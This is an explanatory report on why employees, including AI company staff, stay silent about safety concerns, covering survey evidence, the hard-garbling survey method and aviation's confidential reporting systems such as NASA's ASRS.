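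Employees who say nothing to managers about a problem can still talk about it a lot with colleagues. Of the 34 interviewees who had held something back, 26 believed that others knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Many had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to other people. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which draws on interviews with a dozen employees of AI companies, describes similar talk among staff. After the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. However, six of the dozen said that some workers were also urging top executives to pause development. Such worries about the pace of the whole industry are easier to share than a suspicion about one model that a colleague built.

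### What the larger surveys measure

Larger surveys of American employees give lower figures, partly because their questions differ. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, a third of the workers feared negative consequences from reporting misconduct. Mediafax's *Sondaj cu rezultat surprinzător în SUA* covers a survey of 600 US employees by the management consultancy Radical Candor, in which six in ten hesitated to voice concerns at work. Neither figure measures how many people stayed silent, since someone can hesitate and then speak, or feel no fear and stay quiet because speaking up seems pointless. Outten & Golden, a law firm, and Radical Candor may also gain business from a worrying result.

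*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity or its vesting.

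The 82% figure is easy to overinterpret. It counts a person who kept quiet about an exaggerated benchmark score the same as one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. It also covers a whole working history, so it does not show whether the typical respondent kept quiet about one concern or fifty. The survey may have attracted unusually worried people, since 72% of respondents would support a memorandum to pause AI capability, or the industry's staff may really be that worried. The answer about equity is probably the most informative, because it points to a financial cost that nurses and pilots mostly do not face. In the reporting inequality, unvested shares worth several years' salary would make *L*, the size of the loss, very large.

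People who only use AI at work report pressure too. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* describes a survey of knowledge workers and IT leaders by GoTo, a software company. It found that 83% feared being blamed or fired over an AI-related mistake, and 31% of employees felt an unspoken pressure to keep quiet about such mistakes. Another 14% had reported an AI error to a leader and been told to keep it quiet. These people spoke up despite any fear they had, but the information stopped with the leader. Surveys of speaking up rarely cover how recipients respond.

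A better survey of AI company staff would cover particular concerns and what happened to them. AIWI has designed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. The core questions take five minutes, and respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

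The design also shows how hard it is to survey this group. To protect respondents, AIWI promises not to track internet addresses or collect metadata. To keep out impostors, it asks trivial questions that only an insider would get right, and it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. That monitoring is hard to reconcile with the promise not to collect metadata, and a nervous employee might notice. The small pool of potential respondents makes the problem worse.

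Even in an honest and representative survey, what people say they would do will differ from what they do. Someone who ticks "I would report it" doesn't have to spend time on a report, risk a friendship, or decide while still unsure that anything is wrong. Questions about past behaviour are better, but people forget small doubts that came to nothing, which are a large part of what an early warning channel is meant to collect.

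### Who reports, where, and what happens to them

Most people seem to try their own organisation first. AIWI cites data from the whistleblower programme of the SEC, the American financial markets regulator, showing that three-quarters of award recipients had tried to address the problem internally before going outside. AIWI expects the same at AI companies, partly because research and engineering depend on open discussion. The SEC figure covers only people who won an award, so it leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem and everyone who gave up after the first attempt.

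People's expectations of the recipient affect whether they speak up at all. Milliken and colleagues draw on research by the whistleblowing scholars Near and Miceli, in which employees weighed the likely costs and were more willing to come forward when they expected a remedy. Similarly, Freyd (2026), in *New Research*, summarises a study in which targets of workplace harassment wanted someone to listen to their report and then follow through with real consequences. For a tester with a doubt about a model, following through would mean an investigation and perhaps a change to the model.

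It is much harder to measure how often people face retaliation for reporting than how many fear it. Surveys of people who reported can understate the risk, because those who expect the worst tend not to report. Suppose 100 employees have a concern. Sixty work for managers who would punish half of those who report, and 40 work for managers who would punish only 5%. If ten people from the first group and 30 from the second report, managers would punish six or seven of those 40, or about 16%. If all 100 had reported, the figure would have been 32%. A company that surveys its past reporters could therefore conclude in good faith that reporting is fairly safe, even when its silent employees are right to think otherwise.

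The threat of retaliation can deter reports even if no one carries it out. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that American employers use the prospect of retaliatory firing to keep workers from reporting sexual harassment. When the threat succeeds, there is no report and no firing, so a count of punished reporters would leave these cases out.

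### Hard garbling

Fear distorts surveys as well as reports, because someone who is afraid to tell her manager about a concern may also be afraid to tell a researcher. Hard garbling addresses this for yes-or-no questions. The survey software leaves every "yes" unchanged and changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Anyone who later sees a "yes" in the records cannot tell whether the person answered "yes" or the software changed the answer.

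An analyst can still recover the overall rate. Suppose the software flips 20% of "no" answers, and 28% of the records say "yes". If the true rate is *t*, then

*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*) = 0.28

and so *t* = (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80 = 10%. Out of 100 people, ten meant "yes" and the software converted 18 of the other 90. A manager who got hold of the records and picked out one "yes" would have about a 36% chance of having found a real complaint. If the true rate were only 2%, that chance would be about 9%, so each complainer has more cover when complaints are rare.

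Hard garbling descends from randomised response, which the statistician Warner proposed in 1965. In that method, the respondent rolls a die in private and, for example, must say "yes" on a one or a two and tell the truth on any other number. But she controls the answer, so if she is frightened and rolls a one, she can still say "no". Boudreau and colleagues cite tests showing that people often do this. If enough of them do, few innocent "yes" answers remain, and each "yes" becomes incriminating again. With hard garbling, the software changes some "no" answers to "yes", so some "yes" records appear even if every respondent says "no", but respondents have to trust whoever runs the software.

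In the researchers' model, garbling encourages honesty in two ways. It makes a leaked "yes" weaker evidence against the person, so complaining is less risky. It also makes silence less safe, because a "no" may be recorded as a "yes" anyway. The second effect sounds unpleasant for people with nothing to report, but the researchers looked for harm to workers' mental health and job satisfaction in a follow-up call two weeks later and found none.

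The researchers tested the method by phone at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, whose managers wanted better information about how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers surveyed 2,245 of the 3,578 workers they tried to recruit (63%). Most of the rest never answered, probably because the company had old phone numbers for them. About four in five respondents were women, and the average respondent had less than seven years of schooling. The researchers randomly assigned each person to direct questions or to hard garbling with a 20% flip rate. Interviewers read out a list of acts, such as hitting or threatening, and asked workers whether their line supervisor had done any of these to them in the past year.

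| Supervisor's behaviour | "Yes" in the standard survey | Increase from hard garbling | Estimated rate in all garbled groups | Workers who said they had used an internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 7.7% | 1.9% |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled. The last column, which matters even more for the design of channels, shows the share of directly questioned workers who admitted being harassed multiplied by the share of those who had told the company. Compared with the garbled estimates, the factories' own channels had received reports of roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment, and about a sixth of the physical harassment. Few studies of reporting have a denominator this good, but the true shares may be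 even lower because some victims probably said "no" even with garbling.

Confusion among workers with little schooling, who may not have followed the explanation, seems unlikely to account for all of the increase in "yes" answers. Interviewers asked each person in the garbled groups two comprehension questions, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted all of those people as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained statistically significant. People also seem to have responded to the specific protection, rather than to a script that made the survey sound safe. The researchers asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and the garbled groups were no more likely than the others to answer "yes".

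The study cannot confirm that the extra reports were true. It assumes that nobody falsely accuses a supervisor, which is plausible when the experience is stigmatised and the answers appear only in an anonymous total, but less plausible once a company begins to act on the answers. The experiment was also a one-off survey by outside interviewers. A registered follow-up, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, compares higher and lower flip rates across several Bangladeshi factories that supply a large international clothing buyer.

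Laboratory work gives some idea of what happens when people use such a system repeatedly. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compared ways of questioning informants who feared retaliation. The experiment ran 36 sessions with 720 undergraduates in Switzerland, who earned an average of 37 francs for 90 minutes, according to the data released with the published article. Hard garbling produced more truthful information than direct questions, as the paper had predicted. Randomised response did better than the paper's theory allowed, and a small but persistent number of false accusations biased the results.

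The surprising result for randomised response may come from inexperience. In further sessions, players could learn from others' outcomes, and their behaviour moved towards the theory's prediction. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations cannot rely on randomised response systematically, while hard garbling keeps its advantage in the long run. Employees of an AI company talk to each other at least as much as students in a laboratory, and many could work out the best strategy on paper. However, the students risked only a few francs, so their behaviour is a weak guide to how an engineer would act with a career at risk.

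### Why a garbled survey cannot replace a channel

AI companies could use hard garbling to ask staff every quarter whether they had kept a concern about a model's behaviour to themselves in the past three months. Suppose 300 staff answer and the true share is 10%. If the software flips each "no" to "yes" independently, the random flips alone give the estimate a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Fixing in advance that exactly 60 of the 300 records will read "yes", whatever those people answer, reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points. The Bangladeshi study used a version of this method, called blocking. It protects staff slightly less if the records leak, because subtracting 60 from the total number of "yes" records shows how many of the other 240 people answered "yes".

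This method is less suited to a single technical warning. If ten of 50 testers' records are fixed at "yes" and one tester has seen something alarming, there is an 80% chance that her answer raises the total to 11. The company would then learn that somebody is worried, but not who, about which model, or why. Otherwise, her record is already one of the ten, so the total stays at ten and her warning is lost. Letting her add a description would single her out, because only real reports would have one. The software could invent descriptions for the fixed records, but investigators would then look for faults that do not exist.

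A company also cannot do much to anyone based on one garbled "yes", because that answer is quite likely to be false. Survey answers like this can still help show how widespread a problem is, but they are useless for deciding whether to delay a release. The method belongs alongside a reporting channel, to estimate how much the channel misses.

The Bangladeshi data are also relevant to the information escrows discussed above, which release a complaint only when a second person makes a matching one. In about 40% of the teams, at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment under garbling. When a team had one victim, the chance of finding a second was 8% for sexual harassment, 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues infer that escrows would be unlikely to help isolated victims, and that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. The analysis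 covered only about seven workers per team, so it may have missed some second victims.

AI concerns could cluster more than this, because every tester who works with a faulty model is exposed to the same fault, whereas a supervisor can choose whom to mistreat. But testers often have different specialities, and only one may ask the questions that reveal the fault.

### Trust, anonymity and rank

The same experiment tested two other ways of making people feel safe, and neither had much effect. In some calls, the interviewer tried to build rapport by first chatting about family and hobbies from a script. In others, she did not ask for the worker's production team or the supervisor's name, so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace. Building rapport made no statistically significant difference to any of the three outcomes. Leaving out the team questions had no detectable effect on reports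 of threats or sexual harassment, and its effect on reports of physical harassment, about three points, was borderline significant.

The result about team details suggests that deleting a few fields from a form may not encourage reporting. However, it may understate the effect of real anonymity. The interviewers had called these workers on numbers supplied by the company's personnel department, and leaving out the team's name does not make such a call feel anonymous. Workers may also have thought a promise not to ask for team details was worth little compared with a mechanism that protected them even if everything leaked.

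Rapport may have worked differently for men and women. With rapport, the estimates for threats and sexual harassment rose among women and fell among men, though the differences were too imprecise to rule out chance. All the interviewers were women, and the researchers wonder whether small talk with an unknown woman made men suspicious. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by about 12 points and women's by fewer than three. A company that pilots a channel with one group of staff, such as salaried researchers, should be cautious about applying the result to another, such as contract testers.

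Trust-building did look more useful when combined with garbling. For threats, the group that received garbling, rapport and the shorter list of questions reported more than the sum of the three separate effects would predict. The pattern was similar for the other two outcomes but could easily be due to chance. The measures could plausibly reinforce each other, because a mechanism protects people only if they believe the organisation runs it as described.

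Evidence on managers' behaviour is less direct. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, in which Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, this effect was much weaker among employees who regarded their supervisor as open to input. The surveys cannot show whether speaking up or seeing the supervisor as open came first, since employees who get a decent hearing when they speak up will come to see their supervisor as open.

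The finding fits the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which 32.5% of people said they stayed silent partly because they were inexperienced or low in rank, and 20% partly because their supervisor was unsupportive. This is a particular problem for AI because contract testers and junior staff may read more raw model output than anyone else, yet they have the least standing to say that a release looks wrong. An approachable team leader can help them, but contractors may not have one inside the company. A channel that bypasses the immediate supervisor matters more for these workers than for a senior researcher who can speak directly to a director.

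### Noticing the fault in the first place

The evidence above concerns people who already had something to report. The Movchan survey counts concerns that staff remember having, and GoTo's counts AI errors that employees recognised. Hard garbling can recover answers that people held back, but it can't detect problems they never suspected. A garment worker knows when her supervisor has hit her, but an AI operator may accept a wrong answer without realising it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than one should, makes this more likely.

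This limits what protection can achieve. Suppose a model makes 100 serious errors, and its operators notice 30 and report half of those. The company hears of 15. If it removed every fear of reporting, it would hear of 30. It would also hear of 30 if the fear remained but operators noticed 60 of the errors because they had time to check or an independent source to check against. A company that knows only that it received 15 reports cannot tell which approach would cost less.

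A company can plant known faults to estimate what share of them staff report. It can also separate noticing from speaking up by looking at what operators did with each fault. Asking them afterwards is unreliable, because people easily believe they had spotted an error once someone points it out. Their edits are better evidence. An operator who corrects the model's answer without reporting it has noticed the fault and told nobody, and many AI tools record the correction. Operators who know that the company plants faults will probably check more carefully than usual, so the test is likely to overstate how much they normally notice.

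## Aviation's confidential reporting systems

American aviation has used confidential reporting for half a century. Its main system grew out of a crash that happened after another airline's crew had narrowly avoided a similar accident. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach from about 44 nautical miles out. The captain took the clearance to mean that he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, although the minimum altitude for that stretch of the route was 3,400 feet. He noticed the higher figure on his chart and discussed it with the crew, but again decided that 1,800 feet was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

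Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night. According to Aviation Safety, they missed the mountain, discovered after landing how close they had come, and reported it to their company's new safety programme. United warned only its own pilots. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, praised the airline's programme but called it "most unfortunate" that the near miss had not led to open reporting, an investigation and a wider warning.

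NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) rightly presents the crash as proof that airlines needed a way to share such information. According to the NTSB report, however, the US Air Force and TWA itself had already told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, that pilots could misinterpret the words "cleared for the approach". FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no potential misunderstanding, but the board found that the evidence did not support their testimony. A shared reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have made the FAA change the phrase.

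### A recipient that cannot punish

Bobbie Allen, who ran the government's air safety bureau, had proposed non-punitive reporting in 1966, before the crash. He blamed the shortage of reports on fear of lawsuits, regulation and punishment. Three years later, most of the airlines in one survey had chosen not to join the programme he was promoting.

Within months of the crash, in the spring of 1975, the FAA launched its own reporting programme and promised to waive disciplinary action for most people who reported promptly. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, aviation workers had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA had offered to reduce *L*, the size of the loss in the reporting inequality, but people still had to trust it to keep its word.

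The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation but cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence, to collect the reports instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. According to Billings, it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alert bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others replied to 108 of them, and action was under way on 70. Reynard, who later directed ASRS, gives no figure for the FAA's own programme in the preceding year, so it is hard to tell how much difference the switch to NASA made.

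### How ASRS handles a report

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, invites pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and "any other person" to report actual or potential safety problems. A mechanic can therefore report a confusing instruction before it leads to a mistake. NASA has separate forms for different jobs, which people can fill in online or post for free.

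Each form has an identification strip at the top for the sender's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. Two analysts screen every report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They decide how urgently to handle each one and combine reports about the same event into one record. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline while they hold the job.

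An analyst who needs more detail can telephone the sender. Once the analyst has no more questions, NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Staff remove the names of people and companies from the report and later destroy the original. After that, NASA can no longer reveal who sent the report or ask the sender more questions. ASRS reports become anonymous only after the follow-up, although journalists often call the system anonymous. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

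Reynard explains that ASRS analysts are not allowed to contact other people to check a report. ASRS also has no resources to investigate. If a pilot blames a controller, NASA does not ask for the controller's side. This protects the pilot, because a call to the control tower could reveal that someone had complained, but it means that each report remains one person's account.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified warning to an organisation that can investigate it. It sends urgent warnings as alert bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices. Staff also discuss some warnings with the FAA in a monthly call. NASA has no authority to order a repair, but its briefing lists several useful replies from 2023. After one notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might not see in bad weather. After another, the FAA confirmed that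 two of its charts conflicted on a holding pattern and arranged a correction. In a third case, Charlotte airport traced the problem to a ramp controller's wrong instructions and began working with its controllers.

ASRS also gives reporters a reason to file again. In Reynard's time, each reporter received the stamped strip within days, along with a thank-you letter, two blank forms, the latest issue of the newsletter *CALLBACK* and, where possible, a personal note from the analyst. NASA has published *CALLBACK* since 1979. The newsletter prints extracts from reports so that others can learn from them, and it typically receives more than 1.5 million reads a year. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database after analysts have coded details such as the phase of flight and the human factors involved. Few AI companies would readily publish their testers' concerns this way, though removing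 company names would make it easier.

### What a report protects its sender from

ASRS reporters have two kinds of protection. Under what Reynard calls use immunity, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, as evidence in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Transactional immunity protects the person from a penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation from another source, such as radar. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but under its circular it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend her certificate if all of these conditions hold:

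- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of aviation law or regulations during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she completed a written report and delivered or posted it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

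A pilot can meet the last condition by producing the stamped strip. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he briefly entered controlled airspace without clearance. Another transmission had blocked the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". His mistake suits a waiver because it was inadvertent and other pilots could easily repeat it. If he had filed on the eleventh day, he could have lost the waiver, but NASA could still have learned from the report.

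Someone who broke a rule deliberately cannot get the waiver either, although the FAA is still barred from using her report as evidence. As the theory section described, such a limit may discourage people from reporting deliberate shortcuts. ASRS only partly solves this problem. A mechanic can safely tell NASA about a shortcut that everyone in the hangar takes, but the report will not protect him if an inspector discovers the shortcut independently.

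The protection does not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the sender's name attached. Reynard says staff tell the sender they have done this, but by then the sender cannot withdraw the report. An AI channel with a similar exception would have to explain it before asking for a name, especially if something that seemed harmless when reported could later turn out to have caused damage.

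In July 1979, the FAA narrowed the waiver after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard believes that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme. He also thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, which excuses the reported conduct, but not without use immunity, which only prevents the report from being used against its sender. An AI company can therefore promise use immunity even if it will not excuse everything the sender has done.

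### Airline committees and European rules

The FAA's waiver does not bind an airline, which can still discipline a pilot if it learns of her mistake in some other way. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, addresses this by including the employer in the agreement. The airline, the employees' union and the FAA usually each have a representative on a committee that decides whether to accept a report and how to respond, which may include retraining the person who sent it. The committee rejects reports that involve intentional violations, deliberate disregard for safety, crimes, substance abuse or falsification. By March 2025, American operators ran 767 of these programmes.

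ASRS depends on people trusting a neutral agency, while ASAP sends reports to a committee that includes the employer and the regulator, and relies on the union to balance them. The committee can interview the reporter and change the airline's procedures directly, which NASA cannot do. Airlines can also send copies of ASAP reports to ASRS so that other companies can learn from them.

Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which started in 1982, is closer to ASRS. An independent charity now runs it. Staff know who sent each report, but they ask for the sender's consent before raising it with an airline or regulator, and they publish lessons with identifying details removed. CHIRP cannot grant immunity. It mainly helps people who have tried the normal channels without success or are afraid to use them, which would describe many of the people an AI channel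 is meant to reach.

The European Union combines a duty to report with protection for those who do. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other workers to report listed occurrences within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the organisation identifies a risk, it must normally send preliminary findings within 30 days and final results within three months. Workers can report other hazards voluntarily. Under the regulation's "just culture" rules, employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report except for wilful misconduct, or for a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

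| System | Who receives reports | Is reporting compulsory? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | No | Limits on evidence; waiver of some FAA penalties |
| ASAP | Airline, union and FAA committee | No | Agreement between all three not to punish accepted reports |
| CHIRP | Independent charity | No | Confidentiality |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Employer or national authority | For listed occurrences | Limits on discipline and legal proceedings |
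| Danish law of 2001 | National aviation authority | For listed occurrences | Confidentiality and immunity, with exceptions |

Denmark had tried a similar combination earlier. Its air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report their mistakes because they could face punishment and press coverage. In 2001, parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and largely free of punishment. Failing to report became an offence, as did breaching a reporter's confidentiality. The Danish air traffic control company received more than 900 reports in the system's first year, up from about 15 the year before.

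That figure is one of the most striking in the literature on reporting, but it combines different kinds of event. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. This roughly threefold increase is still large, and it is a better estimate of how often controllers had kept quiet about known types of event. Most of the remaining growth came from problems that few people had reported before, and reports of those are especially useful for early warning. Denmark changed the duty to report, the confidentiality rules and the threat of punishment at the same time, so the figures cannot show which change mattered most.

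### What 12,000 reports a month can show

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022, and private and other general aviation pilots 1,896. Controllers sent 432 and mechanics 289. The system averaged only about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026, its total had passed 2.3 million.

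More people fly now, filing online is easier than posting a form, and airlines forward copies of reports from their own programmes, so this thirtyfold growth does not mean that flying has become thirty times more dangerous. Similarly, the 39% fall in ASRS intake between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, is not evidence that pilots became more careful. The cause of a fall is less clear in ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), which covers programmes run through a foundation for charter operators. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the foundation suggests that the causes could include the season, better safety or fewer people taking part.

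Voluntary reports can at least show that a problem exists. NASA's database contains 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitudes between 1988 and 1994. The real number was presumably higher, but this minimum may be enough to decide whether altitude overshoots deserve attention. A single report can be enough when it identifies a chart that anyone can inspect. However, *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify reports, and the waiver gives pilots a particular reason to report their own inadvertent violations. The mix of reports therefore depends on what people gain from filing as well as what happens in the air.

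Most reports do not lead to an alert. In June 2026, NASA issued 35 alerts, roughly one for every 340 reports received that month. In the system's first quarter, the rate was about one in 11. Early reporters probably had a backlog of unrecorded hazards to describe, and later reports often concern hazards that the authorities already know about. NASA may also have become more selective. An AI company that opens a channel should expect a similar pattern, so the first few months alone would be a poor basis for deciding the size of the investigating team.

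It is much harder to show that ASRS has reduced accidents. Reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and to the training that teaches crews to work together and challenge each other. But aircraft, navigation and collision warnings also improved over the same decades, and no comparable country differed only in lacking a reporting system. Reynard thinks it reasonable to conclude that ASRS has saved lives, but admits that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The specific repairs are better evidence than the falling accident rate, though they don't show how many lives the system has saved.

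### Warnings that did not prevent a crash

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators could compare earlier reports of close calls with radar and other records, which gives a rare estimate of how many close calls go unreported. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), the NTSB's safety data group found an average of just over 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. That figure covers several reporting systems, including ASRS.

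One set of radar-based records showed 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet, or about 67 a year. Even if each report concerned a different one of these encounters, people reported only about a quarter of them. Pilots also received about 15 automated instructions a month to avoid another aircraft, roughly ten times the number of reports. These ratios are approximate because the systems had no common definition of a close encounter. The army's safety reporting system contained no reports of near misses from the area, and helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had triggered collision warnings.

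But the reports that did arrive described several problems that later featured in the accident, including poor communication with controllers and helicopters flying too high. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the FAA did not act in time on the available data or on its own local controllers' recommendations. Price also reports that people in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. More reports might have helped, but the FAA already had enough information to justify investigating the route.

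A similar question arose after an Air Canada aircraft hit a fire engine on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, killing two pilots. *'Please do something'* (Ellis and Hicken, 2026) identified at least a dozen ASRS reports about hazards at the airport from the previous two years. One copilot reported that controllers had cleared his aircraft to cross a runway while another was landing, then stopped it just in time. Another pilot wrote that LaGuardia was beginning to feel like Washington before the 2025 collision.

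Ellis and Hicken note that such concerns are common at airports across the country, even though these reports look prophetic after the crash. Judging whether NASA or the FAA missed a distinctive warning would require comparing LaGuardia with other busy airports, including those that had no fatal collision. The copilot's report deserved attention even without that comparison, because a plane nearly crossing an active runway is dangerous anywhere. A pilot's sense that operations are becoming unsafe is harder to assess, and it is closer to what an AI tester may have to report.

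### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a test case for whether confidential reports can reveal a hazard in new automation. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused a system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Before the first crash, many pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

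Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, at least four American pilots filed reports that the aircraft had suddenly pitched down, according to Inquirer News' *US pilots reported problems with Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). Journalists found reports in the public database within two days of the second crash, and many readers concluded that pilots had identified the fatal fault and been ignored.

Kelleher (2019) describes two flights on which the nose dropped shortly after the pilots switched on the autopilot, and the aircraft recovered after they disconnected it. MCAS was designed to operate only when the autopilot was off, so those pilots had probably encountered something else. Their reports still deserved investigation, since an unexplained dive soon after take-off is alarming whatever its cause. But treating them as early sightings of MCAS credits the reporting system with a detection it probably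 did not make.

Another captain came closer to the real problem, calling it "unconscionable" that the manufacturer and federal authorities let pilots fly the aircraft without adequate training or full information about how its systems differed from earlier models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). He filed after the FAA had issued an emergency directive about the Lion Air crash, so the hazard was already known, but he gave the authorities evidence of how poorly pilots understood the new system. The NTSB later addressed certification assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to failures in its recommendations, and frontline reports are well suited to testing such assumptions.

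Confidentiality made the reports harder to use. NASA had removed the airlines' names, and the reporter who found some of the complaints told KETR (2019) that they contained few details. With only a handful of reports, an investigator would want the flight data and maintenance history. NASA can call a pilot before it removes her name, but it cannot order her airline to produce either. Matching reports to these records would require a way to pass on the flight details without exposing the pilot to discipline.

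A much clearer warning had also come from outside the American system. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had flown the same aircraft, encountered the same fault and landed safely. Their written log omitted some of the most important symptoms, and the next crew took off without knowing about them. ASRS could hardly have helped in so little time. The next crew needed a complete maintenance report and a mechanic willing to ground the aircraft. Similarly, if a tester at an AI developer sees something serious the night before a release, a channel that promises to review concerns within five working days would be too slow.

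### Using language models to read the reports

Nearly 12,000 reports arrive each month and two analysts screen each one, so there is an obvious case for giving analysts help. Language models can search the narratives for similar events even when the senders use different words. Some recent work also uses old reports to construct scenarios of accidents that have not happened.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) presents HaGen, a tool that generates hazard scenarios with a language model. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as damage to an aircraft, and can specify conditions such as clear weather and a final approach. The model then generates a set of contributing factors and a story about how they could combine. HaGen links each scenario to the most similar real reports so that the analyst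 can check it. Including examples in the prompt improved the validity of the results by about 52% compared with instructions alone. Simple fine-tuning, which trains the model further on ASRS reports, made the results worse.

A second version first uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the factors, then prompts the language model to write the story. The algorithm looks for combinations with precedents in past reports. For each size of combination, it calculates the share of possible combinations that have occurred with the chosen outcome, then adds the shares. Suppose a scenario has two causes, fatigue and a late change of runway. If each has a precedent but the two have never occurred together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a maximum of 2. The method also requires scenarios to differ from past events, which pushes it towards new combinations of familiar causes. This version made the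 stories' realism more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the realism scores from 0.12 to 0.02.

The score shows whether something has happened before, not how often, so it is not a probability. Mascia and colleagues also measure realism by similarity to real reports, which favours hazards that people already know how to describe and would make a new kind of failure look implausible. That is tolerable in aviation, where many accidents combine familiar problems, but it is a serious weakness for AI, where a tester may be the first person to see a particular behaviour.

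Even the paper's sample record shows why experts need to check the material. Its coded fields describe an aircraft climbing with a failed flight control computer, but its narrative describes a wing slat warning during an approach. A model trained on mismatched records could learn combinations that never occurred.

*Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a 2025 slide presentation by NASA researchers, describes using language models to find what people did well when something went wrong. ASRS analysts have long coded the actions that stopped an incident from becoming an accident, but nobody could reread two million reports by hand to look for such behavior. The researchers suggest applying the technique to other kinds of safety report. For AI, it could reveal how operators catch bad answers, such as by checking logs or asking the same question twice, which would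 help with the problem of unnoticed errors.

An AI company might use its own model to sort concerns about that model. This would be convenient, but a fault in the model could affect how it classifies reports of that fault. Human reviewers should at least read a random sample of the concerns the model marks as unimportant.

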